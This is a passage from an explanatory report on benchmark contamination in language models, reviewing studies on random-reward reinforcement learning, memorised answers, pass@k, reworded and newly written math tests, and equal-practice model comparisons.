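reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 199.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 198 earns about 0.5.

With this reward, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Reversed rewards, which reinforced bad answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the earlier gains from random rewards.

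The evidence for contamination is strong, but arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in kind as well as in novelty, and writing Python may help less with long sums than with word problems. AIME is a closer comparison because its questions are similar from year to year. For Shao and colleagues' model, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while changes across the imperfect rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025. Contamination would produce this pattern, but on a 30-question contest the gap is about two questions.

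The experiment also produced evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually received a higher average reward than the best of its 16 attempts had received before this training. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct also improved, but never passed that mark.

### Tracing memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, investigated how a memorised answer reaches the output. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards. As that training went on, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text, including the question. For Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell.

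A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 28 in this case. Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and checked whether the correct answers returned. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the model's internal state to use it.

They tested this by restoring the old parameters in parts of the trained model. On MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, restoring layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy from 98% to 86%. On the matching group of LiveMathBench questions, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored.

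The weak point is how they identified leaked questions. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the same would happen if the model had learned to solve it. In the later test, the untrained model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions they had counted as leaked, so chance or formatting had probably caused many of the original wrong answers. When Wu and colleagues gave models 60% of each question in MinervaMath, the other main "contaminated" test, the models showed almost no sign of having memorised it.

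Yan and colleagues got a better estimate of the effect's size by building a detector for the memorised route and weakening the route only when the detector fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers, and weakening the route made 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that the route exists, but the route directly accounts for only about 15% of the newly correct MATH-500 answers.

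The results for Qwen3-8B are mixed. Like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it completed partial questions, and its later layers changed in a similar way. But spurious training strengthened its recall less, and its results in the copying experiment were closer to those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues conclude that memorised answers play a smaller part in Qwen3-8B's gains.

Spurious rewards also raised LiveMathBench scores slightly, which memorised answers cannot explain. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

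### Success over many attempts

Training can bring out memorised answers, but it may also bring out a real skill that the base model has and uses unreliably. Researchers look for such skills by measuring pass@k with a large k.

Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy result, so researchers usually collect a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. For each question,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

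where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. The score for a test is the average over its questions.

Suppose a test has two questions and a model answers each one 128 times, before and after training. These numbers are invented.

| | Correct answers out of 128 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 32 → 96 | 25.0% → 75.0% | 100% → 100% |
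| Question B | 2 → 0 | 1.6% → 0% | 75.2% → 0% |
| Average | | 13.3% → 37.5% | 87.6% → 50.0% |

Training nearly triples pass@1, but the model can now solve only one of the two questions. If the model had kept its two correct answers to question B, pass@1 would still have risen, to 38.3%, and pass@64 would have stayed at 87.6%.

Reinforcement learning can easily have this effect. If the model attempts question B eight times during training, there is only about a 12% chance that at least one attempt is correct. Most of the time there is nothing to reward on question B, while rewards on question A keep shifting the model towards the methods that work there.

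Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt (k = 1), but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

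In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and held back 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training questions | pass@1, held-back questions | pass@256, training questions | pass@256, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

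During the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by about the same amount on the training questions and the held-back questions, so the model was learning something that carried over to new problems. The last 300 steps added 16 points on the training questions but only 3 on the held-back ones, so by then the model was mostly learning the particular questions it was trained on. Meanwhile, its pass@256 on the held-back questions fell by 5 points.

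Yue and colleagues also listed which of the 30 AIME 2024 questions each model ever solved. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 23. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23.

### Lucky guesses and recalled answers

AIME answers have only 1,000 possible values, and Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in that many attempts. Models don't guess at random, but a high pass@1024 score on AIME is still weak evidence of skill.

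The team therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions. The base model had solved seven AIME questions in fewer than 5% of its attempts. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For the trained model, four out of six did.

One of the base-model solutions that they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel. The question asks how many residents of a town own all four of the items it lists. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later subtracts 805 instead of 905. This could be luck, or the model might have partly remembered the answer. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete 13% of the AIME 2024 questions from their openings, so contamination may be inflating the base model's pass@k as well.

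Luck is a less plausible explanation for the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. For a range of 51 LiveCodeBench problems, Yue and colleagues list 23 that the starting model solved and 20 that the trained model solved. The starting model had solved all but one of those 20.

Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions stayed well above its base model at every k. If that holds generally, the new abilities of a small model like VibeThinker-3B came mostly from its unnamed teacher models, and reinforcement learning mainly made those abilities reliable.

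### The case for longer training

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time. One objection is that a few hundred training steps may be too few. Researchers at NVIDIA tested this with prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL).

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and training took about 16,000 processor-hours. Like many teams, they penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent version of the model, which let it move further from its starting point.

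Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from familiarity with the task, because the starting model had put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for answer tags. On the harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made little progress. The team also used parts of its final tests, including AIME 2024, to decide when to intervene in training, which probably inflates those scores a little.

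These are pass@1 scores, so they do not address Yue and colleagues' argument. NVIDIA's follow-up, *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, does address it, reporting that both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising over more than 3,000 steps. However, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance then stalled or declined. The company's next method, BroRL, has the model write many more answers to each question. This is a sensible response to the problem with question B, since a rare correct answer is more likely to appear in more attempts.

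The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training questions follow a planned order, or curriculum. The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest, because Yue and colleagues tested mostly short training on a fixed set of questions, while their critics changed the length of training, the number of attempts or the choice of questions. Short, standard RLVR seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable. There is some evidence that other forms do more, and no good reason to think they can't. A convincing test would use newly written questions, allow many attempts per question, and check the reasoning as well as the answers.

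### Models with known pre-training data

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data Qwen models were pre-trained on, so it is hard to tell what reinforcement learning brought out. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pre-training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data.

The data included three sets of worked mathematics problems, each in a recognisable style. TinyGSM's solutions are written in one kind of code, OpenMathInstruct1's in another, and OpenMathInstruct2's in ordinary language. After pre-training, the models wrote in a mixture of these styles. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with GSM8K questions and tracked which style the models used.

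The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's style during its first pass over the questions, which was also when its accuracy rose most. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

Reinforcement learning usually settled on the style that had been most accurate to begin with, but not always. One model first wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, then settled on TinyGSM, the more accurate of the two. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, reinforcement learning amplified that less accurate style instead, and the model's accuracy fell.

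The larger model, pre-trained on the same data, shifted toward ordinary language. Results about what reinforcement learning brings out in one model may therefore not apply to models of other sizes.

This closely resembles Qwen2.5-Math's move towards Python, except that here the researchers knew where the style came from. A model pre-trained on TinyGSM alone also improved, even though it had only one style to use, so choosing a style was not the only source of improvement. The experiment is limited because its models are far smaller than VibeThinker-3B. The three sets of worked problems also came largely from GSM8K's own training questions, so reinforcement learning could raise scores without teaching the models much that was new.

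### Why a latent skill still counts

Bringing out a latent skill makes a model more useful. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of Yue and colleagues' held-out problems when given 256 attempts at each, but only 10% on a single attempt. Someone who doesn't know the answer cannot pick the one correct solution out of 256, and a majority vote will not find it either. Training raised the single-attempt score to 28%, and one attempt takes a tiny fraction of the computation of 256. Repeated attempts are a more realistic alternative for code, where tests can identify a working program.

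One can also reasonably object to saying that the base model "already had" the skill, since a student who solved a problem once in 256 tries would not get credit for knowing how to do it. Long problems require many correct steps in a row, and making each step more reliable is a large part of what people mean by getting better at mathematics. Still, a rise in pass@1 alone is not evidence that the model can now solve problems that were previously beyond it.

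Whether a gain comes from new or latent skill does not determine how far it extends. A latent skill in algebra can be domain skill that works on every algebra test. But deleting a chat template or moving an answer into a box removes an obstacle on one kind of test, so those gains count as task familiarity.

VibeThinker-3B's base model, like its predecessor's, is too old to have memorised AIME 2025 or AIME 2026. Weibo could learn much more about the gain by measuring pass@k on new problems just before and just after reinforcement learning, and by repeating a short stretch of that training with random rewards. Both checks would be inexpensive. Shao and colleagues found that models which had already been through reinforcement learning gained little from almost any reward, so a fine-tuned model might not improve at all with random rewards. In that case, Weibo could be much more confident that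 the correct rewards caused the improvement.

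## Reworded questions and newly written tests

Repeating a model's training with random rewards requires the training code, the data and a lot of computing power. People who can only run the finished model can still look for memorised answers by changing the test questions, or writing new ones, and checking how much the score drops.

### Four ways to change a question

The table shows a problem from MATH and four altered versions. The original and the last version are adapted from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), and the other three are invented.

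| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit at a round table, and the host picks three at random to speak. How likely is it that the three sit in consecutive seats? | 1/12 |
| Changed number | The same question with twelve people | 3/55 |
| Paraphrase | A host draws three speakers by lot from the ten guests at a circular table. What is the chance that they form an unbroken row? | 1/12 |
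| Irrelevant fact | The original, plus "Four of the ten wear glasses" | 1/12 |
| Changed condition | The three speak in a set order. How likely is it that the second speaker sits next to both the first and the third? | 1/36 |

There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten, and in 10 of them the three sit together, which gives 1/12. In the last version the second speaker must also be the one in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders.

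Changing a number in a question exposes memorised items, because a model that has only stored the answer "1/12" will now be wrong. A model that has practised this type of question can still answer, so the change does not detect task familiarity. New numbers can also make a problem harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that they alter the mathematical constraints as well as the surface.

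If a model scores lower on paraphrased questions, it was relying on the exact wording. An unchanged score proves little, because the model may match a reworded question to the original and give the memorised answer.

Adding an irrelevant fact to a question can reveal a model's reliance on familiarity with that type of task. Almost every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so a model trained on thousands of these problems may have learned to use every number it is given.

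Changing a condition in a problem tests whether the model notices that the old method no longer works. The wrong answers are more informative than the score. Huang and colleagues gave the last version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times. It answered correctly ten times, and in about three of the ten failures it changed the problem back to the original and answered 1/12.

### A new test written to match an old one

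By 2024 many researchers suspected that GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, had leaked into training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a private test of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from language models.

A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the team matched the old problems' number of solution steps and size of answers. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

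The table compares smaller and larger models from the same families.

| Family | Smaller model, GSM8K → GSM1k (%) | Larger model, GSM8K → GSM1k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion: 50.2 → 44.8 | 70 billion: 81.7 → 80.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion: 75.2 → 69.0 | 70 billion: 91.4 → 90.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 7 billion: 55.2 → 49.2 | 70 billion: 80.6 → 77.2 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion: 14.1 → 11.6 | 70 billion: 55.2 → 54.4 |
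| Gemma | 2 billion: 18.5 → 17.0 | 7 billion: 51.9 → 47.6 |

In four of the five families, the smaller model's score fell more. The exception is Gemma, whose 2-billion-parameter version already scored low. The biggest drop in the study was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Scores for frontier models of the time hardly changed; GPT-4o's, for example, went from 93.1% to 92.9%.

For a model that scores around 50%, the gap between the two tests has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the smaller drops could be chance. The gaps also depend on the prompt. When the prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's drop shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored only 19% on GSM8K with the standard prompt, and 3 points higher on the new test. With the outside examples, it scored 76% on GSM8K and 6 points lower on the new test.

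The score of Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, dropped by about 7 points under both prompts. Yet the model assigned a fairly low probability to the text of the GSM8K questions, so it had probably not memorised them word for word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model may have leaked information about the correct solutions. They also point out that developers can overfit a test without training on it, by keeping whichever checkpoint scores best.

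### Reading a drop

A fall in score can mean that the model had memorised the old questions or that the new ones are harder. A larger model with the same original score helps to separate the two:

excess drop = small model's drop − larger model's drop

Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 56.6% on GSM8K and 50.4% on GSM1k, a drop of 6.2 points. Llama 2 70B had a similar GSM8K score, 55.2%, but dropped only 0.8 points, to 54.4%. Phi-2's drop was therefore 5.4 points larger. The standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points if the four scores are treated as independent, so the larger drop is a likely but not certain sign of overfitting.

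The result also reflects fairly well on Phi-2, which kept about nine-tenths of its GSM8K score on previously unpublished problems and came within 4 points of a model 26 times its size. Memorised items may have added something to its GSM8K score, but they can't have produced most of it.

The excess drop will be too small if the larger model had memorised some of the questions too. It can also mislead because two models with equal scores may fail for different reasons. A small model that reasons well but makes arithmetic slips will lose more when the numbers get bigger, even if it has memorised nothing.

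### Changed numbers and a dispute about statistics

That last possibility became important in the argument over *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and others with an irrelevant fact.

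| Model (accuracy in %) | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Mathstral (7 billion) | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct (27 billion) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
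| o1-preview (size undisclosed) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy much less than changing the numbers did. The Apple team concluded that language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of really reasoning.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), objecting mainly that 100 original questions are too few. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 5.9-point drop could be chance. Testing the models one at a time, they found three that did significantly worse on the new versions and one that did significantly better. Two of those four results may come from a copying error, because Apple's table gives the base and instruction-trained Gemma 7B identical scores on the new versions, and does the same for Llama 3 8B.

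Ivanova and colleagues also argued that the new questions were harder. In the one template Apple printed in the paper, the original question had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would cut Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. If the other templates were similar, this would explain most of the drop.

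Mirzadeh and colleagues answered both points in a later version of the paper. They argue that a pupil who understands a school problem will solve it whatever names it uses, so treating each answer as a weighted coin toss is wrong. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. On arithmetic, 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions.

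Their first reply is fair if the question is whether a model reasons perfectly, since a few failures on renamed problems are enough to show that it doesn't. But anyone who wants to know how much of a GSM8K score came from memorisation still has to rule out chance. The arithmetic figures are also less reassuring than they look, because small errors add up. Over four calculations, the difference between 98.9% and 98.3% accuracy grows to about 2 points.

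*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) supports a middle position. It retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Eight models' performance changed significantly. Chance alone would produce about one such change, so the effect is probably real for some of them. But the numbers in the new questions did tend to be larger, and after adjusting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant.

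Długosz and colleagues concluded that only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code for a computer to run, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. That explanation is less convincing for Phi-2's drop on GSM1k, where the sizes of the answers had been matched.

### Facts that may not be irrelevant

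The drops in the table's last column are far too large to be due to chance, and the critics agreed. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

This looks like task familiarity, a habit of turning every number into an operation. The added facts could also reasonably seem relevant, since people usually have a reason for mentioning details such as the size of some kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this second explanation by generating 945 questions with added facts and having GPT-5.5 remove any in which the fact might reasonably affect the answer, which left only 117. On the full set, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models had drops much like those Apple reported.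 On the 117, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Ambiguity therefore explains much of the effect for strong models. However, the filter keeps only facts that GPT-5.5 labels clearly irrelevant, and these may also be the easiest to ignore. The re-run included no small open models, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall to 22.4% may still be partly due to a tendency to use irrelevant facts.

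### When the old method no longer works

The third early study tested whether models can detect when a familiar method no longer works. Huang and colleagues had 12 doctoral students alter 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The original method still worked after a "simple" change but not after a "hard" one. Both kinds of change always altered the answer. The students kept their edits as small as possible so that the new problems still looked like the originals.

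| Model (accuracy in %) | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion) | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct (7 billion) | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (size undisclosed) | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| o1-mini (size undisclosed) | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Qwen lost 31.6 points on the hard changes. GPT-4 Turbo started at nearly the same score and lost 22.6, so most of Qwen's drop probably reflects harder problems. Qwen lost 9.0 points more than GPT-4 Turbo on the hard changes and 5.4 more on the simple ones. With 279 problems, each of these differences has a standard error of up to about 6 points, so a single pair of models isn't enough to tell whether the extra drop is real.

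Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's public training set, which developers are free to train on. On simple changes to these problems, Qwen's score fell by 9.2 points while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by 1.2. On simple changes to the test problems, Qwen's score fell by 4.4 points, less than GPT-4 Turbo's drop of 6.1. Qwen's larger drop than GPT-4 Turbo's on the simple changes overall therefore came entirely from the training set problems, and is not evidence that its developers trained on the test problems.

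MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, is a much clearer case on the same split. It solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% after simple changes. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% before the changes and 7.8% after. Nearly all of its success on the training problems therefore depended on having seen them.

On the hard changes, Qwen's accuracy fell more than GPT-4 Turbo's on both the training and test problems. This is consistent with Qwen having learned good methods but being worse at judging when to use them, which would make its domain skill real but narrow. Stronger models also make this mistake. Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of the 20 o1-mini errors they read to memorised methods or assumptions.

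### Small reasoning models

Most of these models came out before reasoning models like VibeThinker-3B, which write long solutions and check their own work. *VAR-MATH* (2025) tested the newer kind by turning AMC and AIME problems into templates and scoring the models' answers to the resulting variants in two ways. The strict rule gives a model credit for a problem only if it solves every variant, while the softer rule gives partial credit for the variants it solves.

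| Model (score in %) | Original | Strict rule | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS (7 billion), one set of AIME problems | 40.8 | 23.8 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (671 billion), same set | 86.8 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS, another AIME set | 32.7 | 17.1 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, same set | 81.5 | 61.3 | 75.2 |

The strict rule would lower the score of any model that is sometimes wrong, so the small model's result under it doesn't by itself show that the model is fragile. A model with an 80% chance of solving each variant would solve all four only 41% of the time. With partial credit, which is a fairer comparison with the original score, Light-R1 lost 0.2 and 2.4 points, less than the far larger DeepSeek model, so memorised answers can't account for much of Light-R1's AIME score.

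Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse, losing 38.5% of its original AMC score with partial credit, which fits Wu and colleagues' evidence that it had memorised many AMC questions. But percentage drops make small changes in low scores look large. For example, Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by 21.2% on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. If a model solves 3 of the 30 questions on average, a drop of that size is less than one question.

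*RIDE* (2025) rewrote AMC and AIME problems to make them harder, then tested 23 models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Some Llama and Qwen models lost up to 88.9% of their original score, and proprietary models generally lost less. But weaker models would lose more on harder problems even if they had memorised nothing.

Some problems seem to cause failures when altered, whichever model attempts them. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tested whether altering problems made four open models fail. In all 20 cases where two of the models attempted the same problem, both had the same outcome. The sample is small, and most of the failures came from adding a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. Still, the result is a good reason to compare a small model's drop in performance with a larger model's before attributing it to the small model's training.

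Unsolvable problems may be a better test of task familiarity. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy on an olympiad-style problem fell from 100% to 10% when experts altered it to have no solution. A Qwen3.5 model did the same on another problem. These are selected examples, not averages. The failure makes sense for models trained with RLVR on contest questions, which always have an answer, so a model could learn that "no solution" is never correct.

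IMO-AnswerBench consists of olympiad problems that were altered before release. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares scores on the original and altered versions. Grok 4 scored 75.0% on the originals and 73.1% on the altered problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 71.7% to 68.2%, and o4-mini fell from 71.4% to 67.9%. VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4% on the altered problems, so memorised answers from the original contests can't fully explain that score. But the altered problems had been public for about seven months when Weibo released the model, so this is weaker evidence than a new contest would provide.

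### New contests and dated problems

Mathematics contests provide new questions every year, written by people who aren't trying to test AI. MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich, runs models on contests soon after they take place. LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming problems was published, so anyone can score a model only on problems newer than its training data.

A test with dated questions becomes weaker evidence as the questions age, because newer models may have trained on them. The newest problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench are from spring 2025, so they had been public for about a year when VibeThinker-3B came out. AIME 2026 was about four months old. The LeetCode contests were only weeks old, which makes them better evidence. The surest approach is to use a contest held after the model's release, because it doesn't require trusting the developer's account of the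 training data. Private tests can stay useful longer, but outsiders can't inspect the questions.

Contests also vary in difficulty from year to year, so a lower score on the newer one does not prove contamination. A better test compares gains over the same starting model. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' measurements, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by about 8 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, although both models scored lower on AIME 2025. Memorising the 2024 questions would have made the 2024 gain larger.

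*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 12.5% to 23.1% on AIME 2024 and from 9.8% to more than 20% on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues had found signs that a larger Qwen3 base model had memorised questions from AIME 2024 but not from AIME 2025. If recalled answers had produced most of the gain, the gain should have been much smaller on AIME 2025. However, each contest has only 30 questions, so this comparison could detect only a large difference.

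### New questions in a familiar format

A high score on a newly written test is strong evidence that the model did not rely on memorised items, but familiarity with the type of task can still raise the score. A model trained on thousands of AIME-style questions, for example, will already be familiar with the kind of question in next year's contest. GSM1k has the same limit because it was designed to match the style of GSM8K as closely as possible.

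Testing models on new kinds of task addresses the problem more directly. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) use the title term for training data that includes examples of a task, whether or not it includes the test questions. They tested 12 models on 16 sets of classification problems, some published before each model's training data was collected and some after. On the older sets, the models were much more likely to beat a baseline of always choosing the most common label. They rarely beat it by a significant margin on tasks they could not have seen.

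Models trained specifically for each task did about equally well on old and new tasks, so the newer ones do not seem to have been harder. But the language models being tested had seen both test questions and practice examples from the older sets, so the comparison cannot separate memorising items from familiarity with the task. A search of Vicuna's fine-tuning data found 33 examples of one task, on which Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA, the model it was built from. Vicuna also gained 10.3% on a task for which the search found no examples.

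The models in that study date from 2020 to 2023 and could do little on unfamiliar tasks, so the result mainly shows that a familiar task can make a weak model look better than it is. It is weaker evidence of what current small models can do.

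## Comparing models after equal practice on the task

A developer can remove every leaked question from its training data and still make an unfair comparison, because one model may have practised the type of task and another may not. Zou and colleagues, for example, guarded against memorisation by checking their training tasks for copies and close paraphrases of 3,251 test items. But their model had practised command-line tasks before it was tested on Terminal-Bench, a test of such tasks, and its rivals may have practised them less. Newer questions don't remove this advantage either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that forecasting models tested on data newer than any of them still benefited from familiarity gained in pre-training.

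Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, as distinct from training on the test questions. Alibaba, for example, included instruction data in Qwen's pre-training. Google and Meta chose the mix of pre-training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing benchmark scores for different mixes.

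Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, and they doubt that anyone could effectively detect or ban it. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level, and the organisers let everyone train that way. The equivalent for language models is train-before-test, which gives every model the same practice before the comparison.

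### The same practice for 56 models

The study covered 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. To measure the newer models' lead, the researchers fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in pre-training, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. The constant α sets how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

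The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each kind of test, making three passes over it. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 worked problems for mathematics.

| Test | Newer models' lead before practice (points) | Lead after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | about 0 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | about 0 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
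| BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level only | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | about 0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | about 0 |

The newer models' lead on GSM8K and MMLU disappeared mainly because the older models improved so much. Many of the older models had been scoring no better than chance.

After practice, the newer models still had a statistically significant lead on MMLU Pro and the hardest MATH problems. The practice material suited these tests less well. Most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, fewer than MMLU Pro's. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant. They suggest that the MATH lead remained because the practice problems contained fewer formatted equations, but the newer models may also be slightly better at hard mathematics.

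To check whether practice alone could create such a lead, the team fine-tuned copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When the team then fine-tuned both groups, the difference fell to less than a point.

Changing the question format gives the best evidence that newer models led on multiple-choice tests because they were more familiar with the task. ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use "cloze" scoring, in which the model never sees a list of options and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had almost no lead under this scoring. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to cloze scoring reduced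 their lead there to less than a point. The questions required the same knowledge in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because a model that trains on 600,000 worked problems may learn some mathematics as well as the format of the test. If so, equal practice would remove differences in both mathematical skill and familiarity with the format. The result shows that older models could catch up with little extra training, but it does not show that the newer models' 19-point lead came only from familiarity.

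Even after equal practice, a developer can also make a small model match a much larger, older one by training it on far more text. The equation does not rule out this advantage, because it compares models with equal computation, not equal size. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times as large, on 2 trillion. By the study's formula (6 × parameters × tokens), that is about 7 × 10²³ operations for the small model and 8 × 10²³ for the large one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

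### Rankings after equal practice

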